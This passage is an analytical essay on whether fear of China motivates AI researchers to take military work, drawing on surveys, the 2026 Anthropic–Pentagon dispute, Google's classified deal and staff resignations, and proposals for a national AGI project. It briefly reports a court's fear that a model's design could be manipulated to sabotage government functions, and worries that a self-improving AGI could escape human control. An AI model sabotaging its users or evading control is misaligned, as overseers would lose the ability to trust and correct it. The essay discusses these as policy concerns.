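These percentages come from very small groups. About 18 of the 21 people in the American disaster-relief group were willing to predict storms, and about 8 of the 19 in the American battlefield group were willing to work on the headsets. The other three groups had between 25 and 27 people each. People very likely preferred disaster relief, but by a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 70 percentage points.

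The battlefield contract was also mild. The survey didn't mention software that picked targets, drones that fired by themselves or surveillance of civilians, although such uses had done most to provoke the protests of 2018. It arguably made AI professionals look more cooperative than they were by leaving out the work they were most likely to refuse.

There is a reasonable case for not asking about killer robots. The experiment was meant to show whether people reject all Pentagon work or only some of it, and a question about killer robots would mostly have measured what they thought of those weapons. Willingness fell below half even for the headsets, so the design didn't hide the objection to combat. In their written answers, several people also named the uses they disliked most.

 

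Across all five contracts, 64% of the 118 participants were willing to do the work. This average depends on the mix of contracts, and 47 participants had read about the disaster relief contract.

None of the five project descriptions mentioned an enemy, and none of the projects required secrecy, a clearance or a move to a closed site. The experiment shows that a project's purpose affects willingness to join, but it doesn't test whether fear of a rival does.

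### RAND's survey: seeing a threat and accepting a weapon

RAND, an American research organisation, asked a larger group about both enemies and weapons. It surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022). Some worked at three large software companies, some worked at defence contractors, and others had graduated from leading computer science departments.

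In all three groups, more than 75% of respondents regarded China and Russia as serious threats to the United States. Nearly 90% of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the country and its NATO allies, according to RAND's key findings as given in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but about a third of those at the three software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. A later CSET summary reports that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

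If at least 75% of the engineers saw a serious threat and 71% disliked unsupervised lethal force, then at least 46% held both views, assuming that everyone answered both questions. These engineers believed in a dangerous enemy but did not accept every weapon against it. Few of those surveyed rejected using force in defence, so most were not pacifists.

Fear of China may still have made some engineers more comfortable with military AI than they would have been without a rival. To find out, researchers would have to compare engineers who feared China with otherwise similar engineers who did not. A "serious threat" is also much less severe than an existential one, and someone who thought their country was about to be destroyed might answer differently.

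RAND also found that engineers trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as elected officials or federal agency heads. This distrust could weaken appeals to out-compete a rival power, even among people who agree that the rival is dangerous. They may believe what they have read about China but doubt an executive who says a particular contract is the right response.

RAND asked how comfortable people were with the military using AI in certain ways, which is close to approval, while Aiken and colleagues asked whether people would do the work themselves. The later CSET summary goes too far in describing its own survey as a measure of behaviour. Nobody in the survey accepted or refused a job, so it measured what people said they would do.

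### Machine-learning researchers and lethal weapons

Most of the people in these surveys were engineers at companies. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) instead reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted in September and October 2019, 524 answered at least some of the questions.

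Like the engineers in the other surveys, the researchers objected much more to some military uses of AI than to others. When asked about colleagues working on these uses in the country where they lived, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. On average, they slightly supported the logistics work.

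Opponents of each kind of work then said what they would do if their own organisation took it on. For lethal autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid the project. Of all the researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% would speak out publicly. At Google, thousands of people objected to Maven, but only about a dozen resigned. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and threatening to resign is easier than resigning, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat the 31% as a forecast.

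Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's decision to leave Maven. About 59% supported it and 9% opposed it. In the CSET survey, less than a quarter felt negative about Pentagon work. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the two surveys reached different people, and someone with no general objection to military contracts could still be glad that Google had dropped one involving drones.

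These researchers rated "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" lowest on a list of 13 problems when asked how important it was for governments and companies to manage each one carefully over the next ten years. They gave it an average of 1.77 out of 3, while the American public had given it 2.52. Researchers who took their first degree in China gave it 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those who took it in the United States and 1.59 for those who took it in Europe.

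This evidence is weaker than it looks because the question concerned the risks of competition, not the danger of China winning. A researcher who wanted America to race harder might therefore have given a low score. Zhang and colleagues add that some respondents may have thought the risks were real but that careful management wouldn't help.

Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 out of 3, about half the public's rating of 1.56. In the CSET survey, most respondents did not trust the Chinese government at all, but only a minority trusted the American military. Distrust of the rival had not led most of them to trust their own side, which the fourth premise of the race argument requires.

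### Surveys since 2022

A 2023 Morning Consult poll found that more than a third of American tech workers were more likely than a year earlier to work on military projects, according to Axios' *New poll finds tech workers considering defense work amid layoffs* (2023). Fast Company Middle East's *Goodbye Silicon Valley, hello . . . Arlington?* reports that nearly half were willing to have their work used on the battlefield. Republicans in the sample mostly attributed their growing interest to a possible conflict with China.

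These responses are some of the most direct survey evidence for the claim, because people were explaining why their own willingness had changed. But technology companies were laying off tens of thousands of workers at the time, and some respondents who needed a job may have preferred to cite worry about China. The sample also covered tech workers in general, few of whom could design an advanced AI system.

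A much larger survey of AI researchers found little sign that they feared a rival. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from people who had written papers on AI. Only 0.2% gave answers about geopolitics, such as a new cold war, when asked for their single biggest worry. Misuse, misinformation and lost jobs were far more common answers. Respondents were also much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for health or education.

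Respondents had to name their single greatest worry, so the 0.2% excludes any researcher whose second-greatest worry was China. The survey also didn't ask whether they would take a military job. It suggests only that a recruiter in 2024 could not have assumed researchers were already thinking about a race between countries.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. In their own survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, and those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that something can be built may therefore matter here too, as it did for Bethe, although people who want faster progress do not necessarily want to work for a government.

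### Who answered

All of these surveys missed most of the people they tried to reach:

| Survey | When people answered | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September to October 2019 | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | March to May 2020 | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | December 2020 to April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% |

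CSET has published two versions of its survey figures. Its later summary gives 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%, and dates the survey to 2019. At that rate, CSET would have invited about 11,700 people, almost three times as many as the original report describes. Excluding incomplete replies lowers the original rate only to 3%, so it doesn't explain the difference. The 2019 date may come from two focus groups that met late that year.

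The original figures are more likely to be right. They are consistent, since 160 is 4% of 3,995, and the report explains how they were obtained. The later summary gives no reason for the change and refers readers to the original for details. Both versions give the same shares of positive and neutral answers, so the main findings don't depend on which count is correct.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Engineers who hated the Pentagon might have deleted an email about it, or they might have been especially eager to reply. Aiken and colleagues removed the words "defense" and "security" from some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. Respondents also resembled the people invited in where they worked and the size of their employers. Neither check can show that respondents had similar opinions to everyone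 invited.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. RAND had about seven times as many respondents as CSET, so chance affected its percentages less, but roughly 99% of the people it approached did not take part. *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (Ryseff, RAND) set a target of 500 employees each from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and those 1,500 people alone would have exceeded the survey's final total.

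Zhang and colleagues compared those who answered with those who didn't, and found that respondents were more likely to work at universities and had published less influential work by a standard measure. The survey therefore underrepresented the prominent researchers and company scientists whom a secret project would most want. John Wheeler's experience in 1951 suggests that this could matter a good deal, since he could hire graduate students but not established theorists.

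### Researchers in China and Europe

The evidence is much thinner outside the United States. About 8% of the people who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked were in China, but the questionnaire was only in English and had no questions about joining military projects. Zhang and colleagues left researchers working in China out of their results on trust in the military because so few had responded. The researchers who had studied in China and rated competition as more important may have been living in any country, so their answers are weak evidence about scientists the Chinese government might try to recruit.

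Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether European AI researchers became more willing to do military work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This is a serious gap, because the invasion is the nearest recent equivalent to the German conquests that changed Joseph Rotblat's mind. Ideally, someone would have asked the same researchers about military work in 2021 and again in 2023. About 29% of respondents to the 2024 survey lived in the European Union, but they were asked only after the invasion, so their answers can't show a change.

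Some prominent researchers have joined European defence companies. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia note that the chief scientist of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones, used to help run Facebook's AI research group. They also describe growing European military budgets, which will make more research money depend on defence. If more researchers take such work, it will be hard to tell how many do so because they fear Russia and how many because they need the funding.

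### The public and the rival

Surveys of the public have come closer to testing the race appeal. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). It found that 39% supported developing them and 48% were opposed. Support rose to 53% when the question supposed that another country was developing such weapons. However, the respondents were approving of work that other people would do. The surveys of AI professionals described above did not include the same pair of questions.

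Public opinion also offers the nearest available evidence on Europe. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, they rated a system that destroyed enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate.

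In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI slightly more. Going from complete trust in Russia to complete distrust corresponded to a rise in support of only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Believing that AI was good for society was much more strongly associated with support. Distrust of China had no clear relationship with support in any of the nine countries, even in Taiwan.

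People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. Some may have arrived at the race argument without hearing it from a recruiter, reasoning that if AI is dangerous and other countries are building it, their own army needs it too. But the survey can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that people who expect AI to be powerful give higher ratings to both its risks and its military uses.

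## The 2026 disputes over classified military AI

Few of the AI professionals in these surveys rejected all military work, but many objected to particular military uses of AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a public dispute over two of those uses.

Anthropic was already doing secret work. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company says it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

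The Pentagon wanted to end these use limits and told AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. Officials said that if the company refused, they might drop it and label it a "supply chain risk", or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government order firms to supply what national defence needs. An order under the Act would have compelled the company but not its engineers, who could still resign.

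Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He began his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) by affirming the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He pointed out that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

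Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but said that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help make the models more reliable.

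Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, agreed that no current language model should be used in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

Amodei accepted nearly all of the race argument. He believed that the rival was dangerous and that his company's work helped America stay ahead. He objected to surveillance because he rejected part of the fourth premise, that the government can be trusted with the result. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical, like David Parnas's objection to missile defence. A stronger warning about China would not have answered either objection, so even a recruit who believes in an existential rivalry may refuse some of the work.

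### The blacklisting and OpenAI's agreement

President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labeled it a supply chain risk, a term the government had previously used only for foreign companies. OpenAI reached its own agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the talks collapsing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

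OpenAI claimed to have kept the same two limits and added a third, against automating high-stakes decisions about people. But the contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that the contract fixes those policies as they stood when it signed. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, whereas an autonomous weapon would need one on board.

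On 2 March, after protests from staff and customers, OpenAI announced extra wording that ruled out deliberately using commercially bought data to surveil Americans, one of the practices Amodei had described. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned anyway, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

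Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security functions. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

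On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. By then the dispute was still unresolved after nine months, and other companies had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

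### What the letters asked for

As the February deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon was negotiating with both companies, and the signers wrote that it was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", so the feared rival in this case was another American company. The signers thought the tactic would fail if employees at each company knew where those at the other stood, and they tried to make refusal easier by announcing it together.

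The letter had more than 200 signatures on 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Two days later it had 573 from Google employees and 93 from OpenAI employees, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). By 10 March the total was nearly 900. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so by 28 February about one in 350 Alphabet employees and at least one in 108 OpenAI employees had signed.

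By comparison, about one in twenty had signed the Maven letter in 2018. The comparison understates protest among AI researchers, because most of Alphabet's staff don't build AI. A separate petition gathered about 250 signatures from Google's AI and research divisions within a day or two.

Employees signed several documents that year, and asked for different things:

| Document | Signers | Request |
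|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February | Nearly 900 at Google and OpenAI | Refuse to let the Pentagon use models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, February | About 250 at Google | Stop any deal that crosses the same two lines |
| Court brief, March | More than 30 at Google and OpenAI | Support Anthropic's lawsuit |
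| Letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, April | More than 600 at Google, later about 1,000 | Refuse classified AI contracts |

An engineer could sign the February letter without opposing military work in general, and could still build software for logistics, missile defence or foreign intelligence. The 2018 signers had wanted Google out of "the business of war", while the February signers were defending limits that a military contractor had written into its own agreements. The April letter went further and opposed classified work for any purpose.

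The signers also asked their employers to refuse and did not promise to refuse anything themselves, so their signatures, like those on the Maven letter, are better evidence of what they approved of than of what work they were willing to do.

Unions and activist groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published a broader letter on 27 February. They urged their companies to reject the Pentagon's demands and to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, Bloomberg reports. These workers saw their own government as the danger.

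### Google signs

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) traces his campaign to January, when federal officers killed at least two people during immigration operations. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. As the Pentagon pressured AI companies, he widened his campaign to military contracts.

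Turner didn't think Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. Its AI work depended on a few people it couldn't easily replace, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised the petition to Dean and, in March, persuaded him to sign the court brief supporting Anthropic.

Dean's signature on the brief may have slowed the negotiations. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief had added to their worries. Eight years after the Maven protest, officials still had to consider whether Google's staff would make the company back out again.

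Turner also spent his holidays drafting 25 pages of contract terms. The terms allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis. They ruled out weapons that selected and attacked targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and the use of bulk data to profile people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-person body would review contracts and report to the chief scientist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan, but according to Turner they never did.

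IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed a classified agreement on 27 April, hours after the letter to Pichai became public. The agreement allowed the AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that it "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, but Google got no veto over lawful operations. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

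Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Fortune that Google's terms lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have obtained. He cautioned that the comparison was uncertain because OpenAI had published only part of its contract. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that managers told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military. A DeepMind researcher told her that many colleagues hadn't heard about the deal, because the company never clearly announced it internally.

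On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the deals a "counterstatement" in the dispute.

The companies signed the agreements, but not necessarily because they feared China. Google had many government contracts to protect and had watched officials punish Anthropic. Turner had warned Google's lawyers that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could use it in every future negotiation.

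The agreements also did not require the consent of the people who built the models. The Manhattan Project needed physicists to move to a secret laboratory, but a general-purpose model lets the Pentagon use the work of engineers who have never applied for a clearance. The anonymous DeepMind researcher had taken pride in "doing AI for good" and now feared that the military might use that work to harm people. An engineer in that position has to leave or change jobs to stop contributing.

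### Rivalry as an answer to the objectors

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, answered Anthropic by appealing to military authority, an argument that does not depend on the United States having rivals. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said the Pentagon would not "let ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

Company executives appealed to rivalry more openly. OpenAI's first stated reason for signing was the "growing threats from potential adversaries" who were adding AI to their own systems, although it didn't name China. Amodei named the Chinese Communist Party and used the word "existential", but he was explaining why a company that wanted to beat China could still refuse two uses.

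Hassabis had already made a similar case for military work in an interview that Turner quotes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to keep the laboratory's technology out of military use. Asked whether he had compromised, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted.

Hassabis had also signed the 2018 weapons pledge, so he may have changed his mind because of a rival, as Arthur Compton did after 1945. But he was also defending his employer's decisions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google, speculated in 2025 that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons. Both explanations could be true, and people outside the company can't check either one.

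Staff who supported Anthropic also used competition as an argument. In their March brief, the Google and OpenAI employees warned that punishing a leading AI company would damage American "industrial and scientific competitiveness". They had a tactical reason to say so, because they were trying to persuade a court that the Pentagon's action harmed the country.

In response to the race argument, Turner wrote that even if America would lose the world to authoritarianism without autonomous weapons, Google could still negotiate over which uses it would supply and lobby Congress for legal safeguards. His point is strong against the claim that rivalry justifies every use, but weaker against someone who thinks autonomous weapons are necessary to win, because his terms would still exclude systems without appropriate human control.

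Other employees may have accepted the executives' argument, but their silence doesn't prove that they did. Some didn't know about the agreement, and one departing engineer told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of endangering their careers. Those who explained their objections publicly emphasized distrust of the government or the company more than any belief that China was harmless.

### The resignations

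Turner left after the April agreement. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his essay. At the time, he knew of only one other person who had quit over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass".

More departures followed in October. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" when Google signed in April, left the company early that month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate both for military deployment and for developing superintelligence safely. He thought the company knew little about how the Pentagon used its AI and apparently could not veto those uses. 王 (2026) recounts the BBC's report of 21 October in Chinese in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work").

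Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned the same week as the BBC's report. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. Biddle (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* how Liguori began to question the company after learning about Project Nimbus, its contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday.

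Liguori said she could no longer work for a company that would help kill people or build technology that made it easier "to escalate the brutality of war". She also told colleagues that she no longer expected general-purpose AI to benefit society. She wrote that racing to deploy AI agents "in this society and historical moment is a terrible idea".

A recruiter who told Liguori that China was catching up would therefore have been asking her to join a race she didn't want anyone to run. An appeal to American survival may also carry less weight with someone like her, who is Italian, lives in Britain and objected to contracts with two foreign militaries. DeepMind's headquarters are in London, and staff there had already launched a campaign in May to form a union over military contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

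Google told the BBC that it reviewed public-sector contracts consistently under its AI principles, gave staff safe ways to raise concerns and prohibited retaliation. Liguori said people feared retaliation anyway. She believed her contract barred her for life from criticising Google, so she may have more reason to speak carefully than former colleagues who have said nothing.

Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori are the four named departures from Google's workforce of nearly 200,000, or about one employee in 50,000. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) notes that the BBC spoke to several people who had resigned or were leaving, so the real total is higher. Even 100 departures would be only one employee in 2,000. The March coverage identified one departure from OpenAI, Kalinowski.

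Resignations were rare even among people who had objected. The April letter had about 250 signatures for each named person who left Google. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, nearly a third of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to resign, over lethal autonomous weapons, though Google hadn't agreed to build those.

Some who stayed thought they could do more good inside. Hassabis has argued that someone "at the table" can help decide safety questions when they arise. Turner replied that objectors had failed to win binding limits in the clearest case they were likely to face. He argued that people who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons should leave, say openly that they had dropped the pledge, or explain how staying was consistent with it.

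Some evidence supports Hassabis's view. In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. But under a contract that allows any lawful use, Google may be unable to conduct a similar review, because the Pentagon does not have to tell it what each use is.

Leaving had also become harder since 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who quit Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that the company had closed the internal mailing lists and social network where they used to organise. A researcher who stayed in 2026 might have been willing to help the military, afraid of losing an income, or still hoping to change the terms.

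### Those who joined

Some people in the industry volunteered. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. Taking an oath to advise the Army part-time as an officer is a more public commitment than keeping a job at a company with a military contract.

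The four are still weak evidence that fear of a rival changes minds. Sankar's company had sold software to the military for years, so he had no reluctance to overcome. All four could keep their civilian careers, much as JASON's physicists kept their university posts, and part-time service was a far smaller commitment than moving to a closed laboratory. They were also executives advising on technology, not the engineers who would have to build it.

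OpenAI's agreement requires people who are closer to the work. The company promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government use its models, and that cleared safety researchers would stay "in the loop". A safety researcher could take such a post out of fear of China, or because they think dangerous software is safer with a specialist watching it. Someone with the second motive might join because they distrust how the Pentagon would use the models without them.

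Defence technology companies such as Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and other military systems, also compete for engineers. Their growth alone is weak evidence that fear of a rival power motivates recruits, because investors and the Pentagon have given them more money to hire with, and an engineer can move for the salary, the shares or the chance to build hardware. A count of applications would be weak evidence for similar reasons, particularly during layoffs elsewhere. It would be more useful to know how many recruits had once turned down military work, and what they said had changed.

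## Proposals for a national AGI project and the people it would need

The Pentagon could use existing AI models without their engineers' consent, but a national AGI project would have to build new ones, so it would need researchers willing to work inside it.

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have a national AGI project running by 2027 or 2028. A core team of "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure location. The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing firms. Researchers would not necessarily become government employees, and he compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for handling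 secrets, and "reduced freedom to leave".

Aschenbrenner expected most leading scientists to conclude that AGI was close, as physicists had concluded about the atomic bomb, and he expected the government to act after they did. Hans Bethe's path to Los Alamos fits that pattern, but in 1950 many physicists who expected a Soviet hydrogen bomb still stayed at their universities. Aschenbrenner didn't explain why AI researchers would behave more like the physicists of 1943 than those of 1950. If the project made it hard to leave, nobody could tell from its staffing levels whether people were still willing to work on it.

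In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark 2024). The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a rating that would put their orders ahead of other customers'. Since the money would go to companies, the plan assumed that their employees would keep working when the government became the client, as Google's managers had assumed with Project Maven.

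A president might also be able to make joining the only attractive choice. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the government could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing hardware that nobody outside its project could train a leading model. Experts dispute whether this would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Researchers could still refuse, but they would have to give up working on the most advanced models. Many might join for that reason, whatever they thought about China.

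### Gladstone's secure site

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, paid more attention to staff. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former special-forces operators, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Guarding the computers would not be enough, because an expert could pass on an idea worth billions of dollars in a ten-minute conversation.

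Harris and Harris want investigators to check where each recruit's relatives live and where the recruit has travelled. Security staff would monitor communications and could ask people to hand over their personal phones and laptops. The project would move to new buildings far from any city, because spies can hide listening equipment more easily among crowded offices. They concede that these measures would slow research and frustrate researchers, and that some people used to downtown San Francisco would not join.

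Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers would come anyway, because they see their work on superintelligence as a calling and would not want "to be left behind". This is a guess, and they don't report how many of the researchers they interviewed would move. They justify the project by the race with China, but they expect researchers to join out of a wish to be present at a turning point in history, rather than fear of China.

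The interviews are hard to check because most of the people quoted are anonymous and parts of the published text are blacked out. Many of the sources have spent their careers looking for spies, which gives them relevant experience but may also make them quick to suspect spying.

Other planners doubt that researchers need to move. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye describes a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They were sceptical that the government could manage a large AI project directly, partly because the specialists already worked for private companies. Laye proposes copying the programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The government would set goals, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies, and the researchers would mostly stay where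 they were.

### The Apollo alternative and the objection to any race

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose the Apollo programme as a better model for a national AGI project than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or about $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian-led. Chessen and Martell argue that a secret, military project would make Americans distrust AI and could provoke a race with China that America might lose, because China builds power stations and other infrastructure so quickly.

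Their plan relies less on persuading a few hundred specialists to work in a secret laboratory. It would pay for AI education, research on methods that companies neglect, and safety work. They point out that Apollo-related scholarships opened scientific careers to thousands of people, including Martell's mother, who earned a mathematics degree in 1962. An open project could also employ foreign researchers who would struggle to get a security clearance.

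Scholarships would come too late if AGI arrived on Aschenbrenner's timetable, because a student who started a degree in 2025 would still be an undergraduate in 2028. Chessen and Martell also want to protect expensive models from theft, which would require vetting at least the people who could copy them. Although Apollo was open, it was still a race against the Soviet Union.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, rejects the goal of building AGI. He calls an AGI race "a suicide race", because a machine better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research and could improve itself rapidly. He argues that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that a country in a race would have no time to find out. He would rather the United States built powerful AI tools for science, industry and defence that stopped short of AGI.

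Tegmark goes too far when he accuses the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI can be controlled. He cites a 2023 statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they said that AI might cause human extinction, not that nobody could ever control it. Still, people on the other side share part of his worry. Harris and Harris report that almost all the AI control specialists they spoke to saw a significant chance that superintelligence would be uncontrollable without major breakthroughs. A careful project would particularly need these specialists, but warnings about China would not answer their objection, because they fear what would happen if America won.

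### What the US government has set up

The US government has adopted the language of these proposals more than their substance. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, so that researchers could train models on the data and use AI agents to run experiments. The department's 17 national laboratories have about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

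The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, not to build AGI in secret. It also avoids the recruitment problem, because the laboratory scientists already work for the government or its contractors, and the companies' engineers can take part without changing employers. Even a very successful Genesis Mission would therefore be little evidence of who would join the project Aschenbrenner described.

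On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force rather than a national AGI project. It coordinates federal policy and consults AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its name follows an order Trump gave five days earlier for the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The force's members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, and the director of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

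### The cryptography request

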